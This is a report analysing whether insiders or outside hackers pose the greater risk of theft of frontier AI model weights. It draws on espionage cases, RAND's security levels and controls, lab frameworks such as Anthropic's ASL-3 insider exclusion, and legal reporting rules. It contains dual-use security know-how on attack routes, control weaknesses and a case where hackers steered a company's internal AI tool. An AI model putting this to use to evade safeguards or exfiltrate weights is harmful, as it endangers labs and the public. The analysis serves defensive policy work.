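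The case is strong evidence that a state will combine insiders with outside hackers to get commercial technology. GE, the American engine maker that Xu later targeted, put the cost of developing one engine at $107 million. GPT-4 reportedly cost a similar amount to train, $78 million, so a frontier model would be at least as tempting.

The case is weaker evidence that the hackers needed insiders. The indictment lists 13 companies the hackers broke into and names insiders at only one. The thefts it describes most clearly were at suppliers in Arizona and Oregon, and the hackers stole data from the Oregon company for about seven months. They had infected that company through a Safran web page, but prosecutors did not link the page to Tian or Gu. According to My TechDecisions, CrowdStrike thought it highly likely that the makers of the Chinese engine had benefited from the hacking, though it could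 not tell whether the engine was a direct copy.

Tian and Gu also worked in China, where Xu could meet them over dinner and French police could not arrest them. An employee in California who did the same would take a much greater risk.

### Stuxnet and the Dutch recruit

Stuxnet had to reach computers at Natanz, an Iranian nuclear site, that were not connected to the internet. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported in *Revealed* that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service for help in 2004. The Dutch had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into the site by posing as a mechanic from a front company. He sent back information the attackers needed to design Stuxnet, and later helped deliver it. He either used a USB drive himself or infected the computer of an engineer who worked there, according to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel*.

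The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant gave a different account in January 2024. According to the summary in *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024), the engineer was Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman working in Dubai, who installed equipment containing the malware in 2007. The equipment was reportedly a water pump, but Ralph Langner, who had analysed Stuxnet in depth, told SecurityWeek that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet".

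The accounts agree that the Dutch recruited an engineer who got into Natanz, but they disagree about who he was. An insider of some kind probably took part, but the details are too uncertain to support many conclusions.

Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) says that neither Van Sabben nor the Dutch service knew the specifics of the operation, so he may not have known what he was carrying. If he knew he was secretly installing something for a spy agency, he was knowingly misusing his access, and the attack was a hybrid. If he thought it was ordinary equipment, he was an unwitting carrier and the attack was external.

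Stuxnet is also an imperfect guide to weight theft because it only had to get into an isolated network. A thief would still have to get terabytes of data out, past any searches and limits on portable drives.

Such an attack could also be expensive. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, reportedly said that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to $2 billion to develop, though two security researchers told SecurityWeek they doubted the figure. Even the lower amount is about 13 times GPT-4's reported training cost. A state would spend that much only on a model whose strategic value far exceeded its training cost.

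### Was the Binance theft a hybrid?

Hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives Binance's account of how the hackers got in.

In June, an employee on Binance's crypto wallet team downloaded a tampered tool. Binance later replaced the computer and changed the login details. In September, a second engineer interviewed for a fake job, met the hiring company's supposed chief executive by video, and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the hackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. They started emptying wallets nine days later and were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft, according to AsiaOne's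 *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

On this account the theft was an external attack, because nobody with authorised access knowingly took part. The engineer who went to the interview may have been looking for another job, but did not know that the interviewers were thieves. The AI tool had internal permissions, but outsiders were steering it, so it was like a tricked employee. The company published its account only five days after the theft, and the classification could change if investigators find that somebody at Binance helped willingly.

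The case also weakens the argument for recruiting insiders. Binance's staff and its AI tool gave the hackers help that an agency might otherwise recruit an insider to provide, and the hackers didn't have to bribe or persuade anyone to betray the company. AI labs use agents heavily in their own work, so hackers might find similar help there. But the Binance hackers only had to send payment instructions, while hackers who took over a lab's internal agent would still have to get out a weights file, which is much larger.

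### Would a capable state choose a hybrid?

The argument that a state would combine hackers with insiders is that a good lab's defences hinder different attackers. Closed rooms, isolated networks and hardware limits on outgoing data are hard for hackers to defeat from abroad, while approval rules and logs of who did what are harder for an employee acting alone to defeat. A state with good hackers and good recruiters can use each where it is most effective. It already pays for both, so combining them adds fairly little to its costs.

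The aviation case supports this. According to Davis's ruling, Zha Rong and Chai Meng, two officers charged with directing the hackers, also helped Xu recruit visiting aviation experts. Because the same officers were running both kinds of operation, they didn't have to persuade a rival agency to cooperate.

RAND's feasibility scores do not measure how much easier hacking becomes with an insider's help, because its experts estimated how well each class of attacker could carry out each method separately.

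One objection is that every extra person could expose the operation. As an illustration, suppose each participant has a 5% chance of doing so. Adding a recruiter and an insider to a team of three hackers would then raise the risk from 14% to 23%. Xu's arrest shows the danger. His hackers could work from China, but in 2018 he travelled to Belgium to meet a GE engineer he thought he had recruited. The engineer was working with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague. Investigators found messages about Xu's intelligence work on their phones.

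Coordination also takes time. Xu's side needed about ten weeks to get from the first meeting with Tian to an infected laptop, and there was some confusion along the way. Eight days before Tian infected it, Gu mentioned that the company was warning staff about a fake email from senior management. The officer had to ask Chai whether his hackers had sent it, and Chai replied that they had sent one in the name of network management. So the hackers may have alerted the company just before the insider acted. Still, ten weeks is short for a state that might otherwise spend a year trying to get in, so delay alone would probably not deter it.

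A more serious objection is that attackers may need only one route. The disputed security reviews of December 2026 suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot yet keep out the most capable states. If hackers can take the weights by themselves, recruiting an employee adds no benefit and creates a risk that the employee might confess. An employee who can copy the whole file also has little need for hackers.

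### How one insider changes the odds

A theft needs three steps: getting into the network, reaching a readable copy of the weights, and getting the file out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that hackers have a 20% chance at each step. Their chance of completing all three is 0.2^3, or 0.8%. If an insider makes one step certain, the chance rises to 0.2^2, or 4%, which is five times as high. If the insider raises the chance at one step only to 50%, the total is still 2%.

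But the agency first has to recruit that employee. If a failed approach always alerts the lab and ends the operation, the hybrid succeeds with probability *r* × *p*^2, where *r* is the chance of recruiting someone and *p* is the hackers' chance at each step. Hacking alone succeeds with probability *p*^3, so the hybrid is the better choice only when *r* is greater than *p*.

| Hackers' chance at each step | Hacking alone | With an insider already recruited | Chance of recruitment needed to make a hybrid worthwhile |
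|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 4% | Over 20% |
| 40% | 6.4% | 16% | Over 40% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 36% | Over 60% |

Against a weak lab, where hackers have a 60% chance of succeeding at each step, a combined attack would make sense only if an agency were quite confident of recruiting an insider. Against a strong lab, a 25% chance of recruiting one would be enough. Better defences therefore give a state more reason to combine the two routes, even though they make every kind of theft less likely.

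The agency's chances improve further if a failed attempt to recruit an insider alerts nobody, because it can then fall back on hacking. With a 25% chance of recruitment and a 20% chance of success at each step, its overall chance would be 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 0.8%, or 1.6%, twice that of hacking alone. It could also start with hackers and look for an insider only if they got stuck, which would avoid exposing a recruiter unnecessarily.

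### Insider or hacker?

The risk of a hybrid attack can't be meaningfully divided between the insider and the outside hacker. In the case where an insider raises the chance of theft from 0.8% to 4%, ruling out all inside help would cut the risk by 80%. Keeping out all hackers would cut it by 100% if the insider couldn't manage the other two steps alone. The two reductions add up to more than 100% because most of the risk depends on both people.

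The answer can also depend on how people count hybrid attacks. If there were ten thefts, hackers might have carried out four alone, insiders three alone, and the two groups three together. Insiders would lead six to four if the hybrids counted as insider attacks, but hackers would lead seven to three if they counted as hacks.

Investigators may not recognise a hybrid attack. At Safran, American investigators raised the alarm because a computer had contacted a suspicious address, which also happens in ordinary hacks. If the company had relied on Gu's investigation, it might never have learned that two of its own employees were involved.

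## How security frameworks treat insiders

Security frameworks set out which attackers a company should be able to stop and what protections it needs. The best-known one for AI labs is the RAND scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5 and comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It puts dishonest employees in the same class of attacker as criminal hacking gangs, so a lab that reaches SL3 should be able to stop both. SL3 is not meant to stop a state that recruits an employee.

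### How RAND scored the routes

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight who worked in security. The others were six government specialists in information security, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two specialists in insider threats.

With their help, the researchers sorted the 38 attack methods into nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and other unusual ways into a network, physical break-ins, suppliers, and "human intelligence", in which the attacker works through people. The human intelligence group contains five methods, including bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate.

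On the study's five-point feasibility scale, a score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, a 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The scores given by Nevo and colleagues for two kinds of hacking and two kinds of recruitment were:

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Finding and using a zero-day | Access to many zero-days | Bribery or persuasion | Planting a job candidate |
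|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2 | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For an ordinary state operation (OC4), these scores slightly favour hacking. Finding and using a zero-day gets a 5, bribery a 4 and planting a candidate a 3. For a top-priority operation (OC5), every route in the table gets a 5. The true chances might still differ, because a 5 covers everything from just over 80% to certainty.

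Even the OC4 comparison is weak evidence about theft, because an attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights. Suppose a zero-day works 90% of the time but leaves the hacker three steps from the weights, each with a 50% chance of success. A bribe works 70% of the time and leaves only one such step. The hacker's chance of reaching the weights is 0.9 × 0.5^3, or 11%, and the briber's is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, even though bribery has the lower score. If the bribed employee works in sales and is also three steps from the weights, the briber's chance falls to 9%.

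The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that labs should put significant effort into reducing it. They disagreed widely about the human intelligence routes, but the two findings are compatible, because an employee can steal without being bribed or planted, and RAND notes that insider threats cut across many of the nine groups. The experts also disagreed more about states than about weaker attackers, so the scores for recruitment by a state are probably among the least certain in the study. Only two of the 32 experts specialised in insiders, and most commented on fewer than half of the routes.

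### Why insiders share a class with criminals

SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, the list of attackers a system should be able to stop. Nevo and colleagues still call insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A lab could therefore meet every SL2 requirement and remain an easy target for a dishonest researcher.

Insiders first appear in OC3, alongside leading criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorist organisations and industrial spies. An insider, such as the senior research team member in the study's example, has far less money and skill than the hackers in this class but has a great deal of access to the company, while the hackers start with none. Nevo and colleagues grouped them together because a robust defence against either requires a comparable investment. They acknowledge that the necessary measures only partly overlap, so SL3 includes everything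 a lab needs against both.

This is a sensible way to plan a defence, but it makes the scores harder to interpret because each OC3 score describes whichever member of the class is best at that attack. For example, the score for expanding limited access rises from 3 at OC2 to 5 at OC3. That could be because criminal gangs are more skilled than lone hackers, or because insiders already have more access.

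An insider working for a state poses a different threat from a disgruntled employee, combining an OC3 insider's access with the money, tools and legal cover of an OC4 or OC5 operation. Tian Xi at Safran, for example, allegedly had the support of an intelligence officer and a hacking team. Protections that stop a greedy employee acting alone may not stop an insider with that kind of support.

Each class on the scale has, by definition, all the abilities of the classes below it, so a state at OC4 can do anything that an OC3 insider can. On this reading, a state-run insider belongs in OC4 or OC5, and a lab needs SL4 or SL5 to stop one. But the definition of SL3 mentions "insider threats" without qualification, and a board member who read only that could easily conclude that SL3 was enough.

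RAND generally placed a protection against an attack at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Bribery scores 4 at OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Planting a job candidate scores 1 at OC3 and 3 at OC4, so by this rule defences aimed specifically at it would start at SL4. That looks late, given how many of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's 2025 cases were North Koreans hired under false identities. SL3 does include background checks on all employees, which might catch some of them.

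### Which controls stop insiders, hackers or both

The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 also has every protection from SL1 to SL3. RAND does not rate its controls by route, but how each one works gives a good idea of whom it would stop:

| Control | Starts at | Stops insiders? | Stops outside hackers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt software updates | SL1, faster at SL2 and SL3 | No | Yes |
| Insider programme | SL3 | Yes | A little, if staff report suspicious messages |
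| Multi-party authorisation | SL3 | Yes, unless a colleague helps or is careless | Yes, unless they control several accounts |
| Restricted interfaces to the weights | SL3 | Yes | Yes |
| Decoy copies of the weights | SL3 | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | Partly | Yes |
| Integrity testing of employees | SL4 | Perhaps, by deterring them | No |
| Independent layers of defence | Two at SL3, four at SL4, eight at SL5 | Only if different people run them | Yes |

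Installing updates promptly does the most to stop hackers but almost nothing to stop insiders. SL3 requires critical updates to be installed within two days on employees' devices and within seven days on production systems. Meeting either deadline would have protected the companies that hackers attacked through the Ivanti flaw.

At SL3, an insider programme includes background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those who can access the weights or other sensitive systems. The lab also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour and may warn them that it will prosecute tampering.

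At SL4, employees with access to the company's internal network come under rules like those the US government uses to protect classified information. People with direct access to the weights face something closer to the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. This would involve some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies.

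Labs at SL4 would also periodically test employees' integrity. Nevo and colleagues are unsure how well such tests predict misconduct, but say that at least some kinds deter it. The tests cover only employees, so they would not catch a hacker using a stolen account.

Restricted interfaces are probably the best example of a control that works against both insiders and outside hackers. A server that doesn't release the weights blocks both a dishonest researcher and a hacker using that researcher's account. Its functions need careful design, since one that returns even a tiny piece of the weights could leak the whole file if somebody called it often enough. At SL4, every connection between the protected system and the outside world must pass through simple, specialised hardware that can't run new programs.

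Multi-party authorisation also becomes stricter. At SL4, even two people acting together need further approval to enter the protected area, and at SL5 even authorised staff can't work with the system alone. These rules mainly protect against insiders, since a hacker abroad doesn't need to enter the building.

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it, by keeping it in a sealed-off part of the hardware. The key that unlocks the weights never leaves that area, which runs only code that the lab has checked and signed. A hacker who took over the rest of the server could not read the weights, and neither could a cloud provider's technician with an administrator's account. An employee who writes or approves the signed code could still build in a weakness, so the lab also needs honest and careful reviewers.

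The experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that labs should adopt confidential computing, but the versions then available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. This gap mattered most when defending against people who could reach the machines, such as data-centre staff.

Two other measures can help catch both insiders and outside hackers. A lab can put a fake copy of its weights on a poorly secured server and set an alarm to go off if anyone opens the copy. Most employees would not know about the decoy, so a dishonest one might fall for it too, though many experts think decoys are ineffective. At SL4, the lab also protects its monitoring logs with hardware, for instance by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network, so that neither an administrator nor a hacker could edit them to hide a theft.

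Independent layers are defences that should each hold even if all the others fail. Nevo and colleagues want more of them at higher security levels, mainly because capable attackers may have several zero-days. If each layer has a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all four layers at SL4 fail is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. But an administrator who maintains three of the four could switch those off, leaving only one layer with a 20% chance of failing. The layers therefore need separate staff as well as separate software.

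For SL5, Nevo and colleagues propose sealed devices that hold the weights and run the model but cannot output the weights. The devices would resemble the hardware modules that already protect important encryption keys. Employees, even working together, could access the weights only through a few fixed operations, so insiders would lose most of their advantage over hackers. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues knew of no such device for AI models. They said SL5 was not yet achievable and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years.

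The experts disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The most controversial measures, including many of the controls on insiders, were those that would slow work or damage a lab's culture.

Of RAND's eight urgent recommendations for labs, only the insider programme is specifically about insiders. The others, which include keeping fewer copies of the weights, hardening interfaces and hiring skilled outsiders to test the defences, help against both insiders and outside hackers. At SL3, those testers receive an employee's login details so that they can see how far an insider would get.

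### Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders

Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), whose numbers do not correspond exactly to RAND's. For its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic said it would check whether a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. Until May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones (Anthropic, 2026).

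ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, and because Anthropic defines sophistication by access, that exclusion would probably cover a senior researcher. RAND uses a senior researcher as an example of an insider SL3 should stop. Despite the similar name, Anthropic therefore promises less protection against insiders under ASL-3 than RAND calls for under SL3.

Eight days after the change, Anthropic announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused the company of quietly weakening its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. The timing supports that criticism. Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote, but it meant the standard no longer covered the employees who start with the most access to the weights.

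In Anthropic's defence, it published the change, and a standard that openly leaves out some attackers is more useful than one that falsely claims to stop them. The company was also still trying to stop insiders. The ASL-3 controls it described in October 2024 included several clearance levels for staff, an insider programme, fake model weights and outside testers to simulate insider attacks. Under the new wording, it no longer promised that these controls would stop the best-placed employees.

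Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February, and the version that took effect on 8 July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. For the industry, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. It recommends the same once models can automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as AI and weapons development.

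Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry recommendations by itself, because developers with weaker protections might then set the pace. If state-run insiders belong in OC4, Anthropic recommends that the industry defend against many of them but does not promise to do so if other developers don't. This is a reasonable position on the pace of AI development, but a less convincing reason for a lab to leave its own weights exposed, since better security makes theft from that lab harder whether or not its rivals follow.

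The industry recommendations also cover senior insiders. Once AI can automate research on that scale, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access could not use it to cause a catastrophe much more easily than they could without it. The controls should bind everyone up to the chief executive. Much of this concerns misuse of models within the company, for example through internal tools with fewer restrictions, but the same monitoring and separation of duties would also make theft harder.

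Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by employees and by AI systems. An outside hacker using an employee's account might also show up in those logs, so this is another control that could work against both insiders and outside hackers.

### Other companies and the law

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework linked its security recommendations to RAND's levels. It recommended SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Since SL2 does not cover insiders, a developer could follow the recommendation on biological weapons without protecting its weights from a dishonest researcher.

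The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the company's own thresholds, "High" and "Critical". These don't correspond directly to RAND's security levels, so it is hard to compare OpenAI's promised protection against insiders with its competitors'.

The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to set a security goal that covers insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers they expect. Unlike Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, the code does not exempt the insiders with the best access.

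California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". But it sets no minimum level of protection, so a company with weak controls on insiders could probably comply by describing those controls accurately and following them. Anthropic deals with such laws in separate documents, so its scaling policy does not contain all its legal commitments.

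Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four approaches for AI. They concluded that standards set by Congress and enforced by a regulator would provide the most security, including against nation-states, but would burden companies the most. Certification run by the industry would cost companies less, but the industry might weaken the standards to attract more members.

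Voluntary cooperation with the government would achieve the least overall, but Mitch and colleagues suggest that it could give labs wider access to government programmes for vetting personnel and testing networks. Network testing would mainly help against hackers. Vetting could be especially useful against insiders working for foreign states, because a company can check a candidate's references but usually cannot find out whether a foreign intelligence service has contacted them.

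### Stricter controls on people who know the ideas

Because research ideas are harder to protect than weights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues created a parallel five-level scale for ideas, with more controls on employees. Participants in their workshop consistently ranked human intelligence (gathering secrets from people) as the most important threat. They were partly concerned about careless talk by honest employees, so the ranking is not direct evidence that deliberate insiders are the more likely thieves.

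On this scale, the lab sets up an insider programme at level 3, with spot checks on employees and software that looks for unusual behaviour. At level 4, it divides its ideas into compartments separated by encryption, so that an operative planted by a state would learn about only one area. Staff must report certain relationships, accept limits on foreign travel, and take holidays during which colleagues might notice something wrong. At level 5, the lab restricts some ideas to people with a government clearance or equivalent vetting, who might have to live on site.

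These controls would be far more intrusive than anything the labs have publicly described. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still think a planted operative would be hard to detect at level 4, and clearances would be an imperfect defence at level 5. Compartments are a better safeguard if vetting fails, because they don't depend on detecting the operative. They would also limit what a hacker could learn from one stolen account.

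A lab may reasonably choose different levels for its ideas and its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab at level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas. The weights' security would also give the ideas some protection, because RAND's SL4 includes an insider programme for everyone on the internal network. But researchers who knew several important ideas could still take all of them to a competitor.

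The workshop participants disagreed about physical security partly along professional lines. Some with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. Professional background may also contribute to the wider disagreement over insiders and hackers, since people tend to take most seriously the attacks they have seen.

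### What level have the labs reached?

Public estimates put the leading labs between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, an industry group, gave that range for most of them in 2025, and the disputed reviews of December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic near the top of it. If both estimates are roughly right, the labs have moved up by less than one level since 2025.

A lab's overall security level is a poor guide to how well it protects against insiders, because SL3 combines protections against insiders and outside hackers. Two labs could both fall just short of SL3, one because it installs updates too slowly and the other because it lacks a proper insider programme. The first would be an easier target for a criminal gang, and the second for a dishonest researcher.

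Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders falls short of what SL3 requires, so a rating just below SL3 seems plausible for insiders even if Anthropic's objections to the reviews are sound.

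## Why public evidence cannot settle the question

The direct way to compare the two routes would be to count how many models insiders and outside hackers have each stolen. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can do this, and the agencies probably can't either, because even the victims don't notice some thefts.

### Thefts that never become public

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so a lab can fail to notice that its weights have been stolen. The CIA did not learn that Joshua Schulte had copied its hacking tools until WikiLeaks published them. A state that stole a model for its own research would have no reason to publish it. RAND says that most intrusions by the most persistent hacking groups go undiscovered for years. The median in Mandiant's espionage cases for 2025 was much shorter, at 122 days, but neither figure can include intrusions that nobody has found.

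Governments and companies also keep quiet about thefts they do discover. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that counting only detected operations underestimates how often advanced attacks happen. Outsiders can't check the experts' claim, but the experts were in a good position to know.

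The most capable attackers on RAND's scale bribe employees and plant job candidates as well as hack, so the secret operations may include both insider thefts and outside hacks. Their secrecy therefore does not necessarily favour the hacking side.

Companies have their own reasons not to disclose attacks. *Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)* (2020), a survey of ways to detect insiders, says that organisations report few insider attacks, partly because they lack evidence and partly because they fear legal liability and damage to their reputation. Companies that have lost data to hackers have similar fears. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public.

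Even when a company hires specialist investigators, they may not find out how the thief got in. According to Ali and Hicks, Mandiant could not identify how 34% of the intrusions it handled in 2024 began. Insiders accounted for 5% of the rest. If none of the unexplained intrusions involved an insider, the true share was about 3%, and if all of them did, it was 37%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide.

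### Hidden cases can reverse a ranking

Suppose public records contain 20 thefts by insiders and 10 by hackers, and that 40% of insider thefts become public but only 10% of hacks do. Dividing each recorded count by the share that becomes public gives 20 / 0.4 = 50 insider thefts and 10 / 0.1 = 100 hacks. Hackers would then be responsible for twice as many thefts as insiders, even though the records show the opposite.

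All of these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the discovery rates:

| Insider thefts that become public | Hacks that become public | Real insider thefts | Real hacks | More common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 50 | 100 | Hacks |
| 40% | 20% | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| 40% | 30% | 50 | 33 | Insider thefts |
| 10% | 10% | 200 | 100 | Insider thefts |
| 60% | 5% | 33 | 200 | Hacks |

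Given these counts, hacks are more common than insider thefts if an insider theft is more than twice as likely as a hack to become public. Nobody knows whether that is true of AI labs, and there are good arguments both ways. A hacker has to break in, which may set off an alarm, while an insider can use permissions that look normal. But once a company suspects a theft, it can question its employees and search their laptops, and police can arrest them. The collections of Chinese espionage cases have the same problem, since prosecutors mostly catch insiders and security companies mostly see hacks.

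Published estimates of how many breaches become public are too vague to help. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018), a study of American companies' financial controls, cites industry estimates of between 3% and 30%. If the disclosure rate for each route could be anywhere in that range, 20 public insider cases and ten public hacks could reflect anything from 20 times as many insider thefts as hacks to five times as many hacks as insider thefts.

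In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) suggest that analysts decline to give an estimate if its plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, which they call "principled abstention". The range here, which comes from ordinary breaches, is exactly a factor of 100. It is probably wider for operations by the most secretive states.

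### Missing attempts and changing defences

Even a complete list of thefts would leave out the failed attempts, as Verizon's breach data does. An employee who turns down a recruiter may never mention it, and a lab may block thousands of suspicious emails without knowing which came from a state.

Mengesha and colleagues make a related point about exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm. Suppose a lab has one insider theft when 100 people can read its weights and two when 400 can. Thefts have doubled, but the risk per person has halved. To adjust for exposure at real labs, an analyst would need to know how many people have access, which the labs do not publish.

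Frontier models are also too new to have much of a security record. Suppose five labs have each held valuable weights for four years, 20 lab-years in total, and every theft becomes public. If each lab had a 14% chance of a theft each year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. If only one theft in five became public, there would be the same 5% chance of seeing none even at a yearly risk of 70%. An absence of known thefts over so short a period is therefore compatible with anything from almost no risk to a very high one.

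Both the labs' defences and the hackers' tools keep changing. Since 2024, Anthropic has added egress limits, OpenAI has reportedly moved engineers to security work, and hackers have gained much better AI tools. Even if investigators discovered a model theft from 2024, it would only show which route worked against that year's defences.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that if a source always misses the same share of cases, its trend can still be accurate. But better monitoring makes a lab more likely to notice a theft, so the share of missed cases can change. If the discovery rate rises from 10% to 20% while the actual number of thefts stays at 50, known cases rise from five to ten, and the risk appears to have doubled.

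### What the lack of a confirmed theft means

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in their safety report that no theft of model weights had been confirmed. This could mean that the labs' defences work, that few thieves have tried, or that successful thefts have gone undetected.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence, the lack of a confirmed theft counts for less if a theft would probably have stayed secret. Someone who starts out 30% confident that a thief has already stolen a frontier model should drop to about 8% if a theft would have an 80% chance of becoming public by now, but only to about 28% if that chance is 10%. For a theft by a capable state, the 10% figure seems closer to the truth.

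The absence of a confirmed theft also slightly affects the comparison between the routes, because it counts more against the route that is harder to hide. Suppose the 30% consists of 15% for an insider theft and 15% for a hack, and the discovery rates are 40% and 10%, as before. After hearing of no confirmed theft, the same person should put the chance of an insider theft at about 10% and the chance of a hack at about 15%. But this adjustment depends on the discovery rates, which are unknown.

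The US government's behaviour provides a further clue, though a weak one. In September 2026 American agencies publicly named six Chinese firms over distillation, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. Officials willing to do that might also have publicised the theft of a model if they knew of one. The clue is weak because the labs' own records can supply evidence of distillation, while accusing a spy agency of stealing weights might reveal how American agencies found out.

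Weak evidence can still rule some things out. If a thief posted stolen weights online, the public would almost certainly find out. Suppose 300 people at a lab could copy the weights, in line with Nevo's "hundreds", and each had a 1% chance per year of publishing them. The chance of a year without a leak would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Several labs have gone several years without a closely guarded frontier model appearing online, so either the yearly chance per person is well below 1% or far fewer people could copy the weights.

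The silence is also strong evidence that criminals don't often steal frontier models and openly sell access to them, but it is weak evidence against secret theft by a state, whether through an employee or a hack.

The known cases show that states can break into companies with large security teams and that a highly paid insider may sell secrets to a foreign buyer. Both routes are therefore possible, but these cases don't establish which is more common.

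### Can expert judgement fill the gap?

Experts with security clearances may have seen cases that the public has not. RAND relied on this knowledge when it listed a few advanced attack methods that several experts had vouched for, despite having no public evidence of them.

Mengesha and colleagues rank expert judgement third among four kinds of evidence, below direct measurement and estimates built from partial data but above abstention. They warn that it depends on who is on the panel. RAND might have scored recruitment differently if its panel had included more insider specialists.

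Many experts also have something to gain from their answers. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about this in *AI Security Priorities*. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that tests AI labs' security, and they disclose that several of the paper's recommendations could expand the market for the company's services. One of the three, Dan Lahav, co-founded Irregular and also co-authored RAND's study of model weights. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers before they checked the paper.

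A conflict of interest doesn't always favour one route. A company that tests every kind of defence can profit from fear of both insiders and hackers, so it may exaggerate the total risk without changing which route it ranks as likelier. A firm that sells employee-monitoring software gains more directly if customers worry about insiders, and one that investigates hacks gains if they worry about hackers.

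AI labs want customers and investors to believe their models are secure, which gives them a reason to play down both risks. Intelligence agencies compete for budgets and may want more power to vet private employees. They also know the most, but often cannot publish their evidence.

More than 20 experts contributed to *AI Security Priorities*, and Gekker and colleagues say the people they consulted consistently reported that states were actively targeting American AI. Agreement among people from industry, government and civil society is decent evidence that states are trying, but "targeting" could mean recruitment, hacking or both.

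### Evidence that would help

Mandatory reports of weight theft would help most if they described the route. The European Union now has a version of this in its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the riskiest general-purpose AI models. The code asks companies to report the theft of weights to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it. The report must set out the chain of events, so it should make clear whether an insider took part. The code is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the law behind it is binding, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing that law's rules for such models in August 2026. The AI Office has no duty to publish the reports, so it may learn about a theft long before the public does.

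California's law is much narrower. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a report of weight theft only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". A government that quietly copied a model and used it for research would not trigger that rule. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, though California must publish anonymised summaries each year from January 2027.

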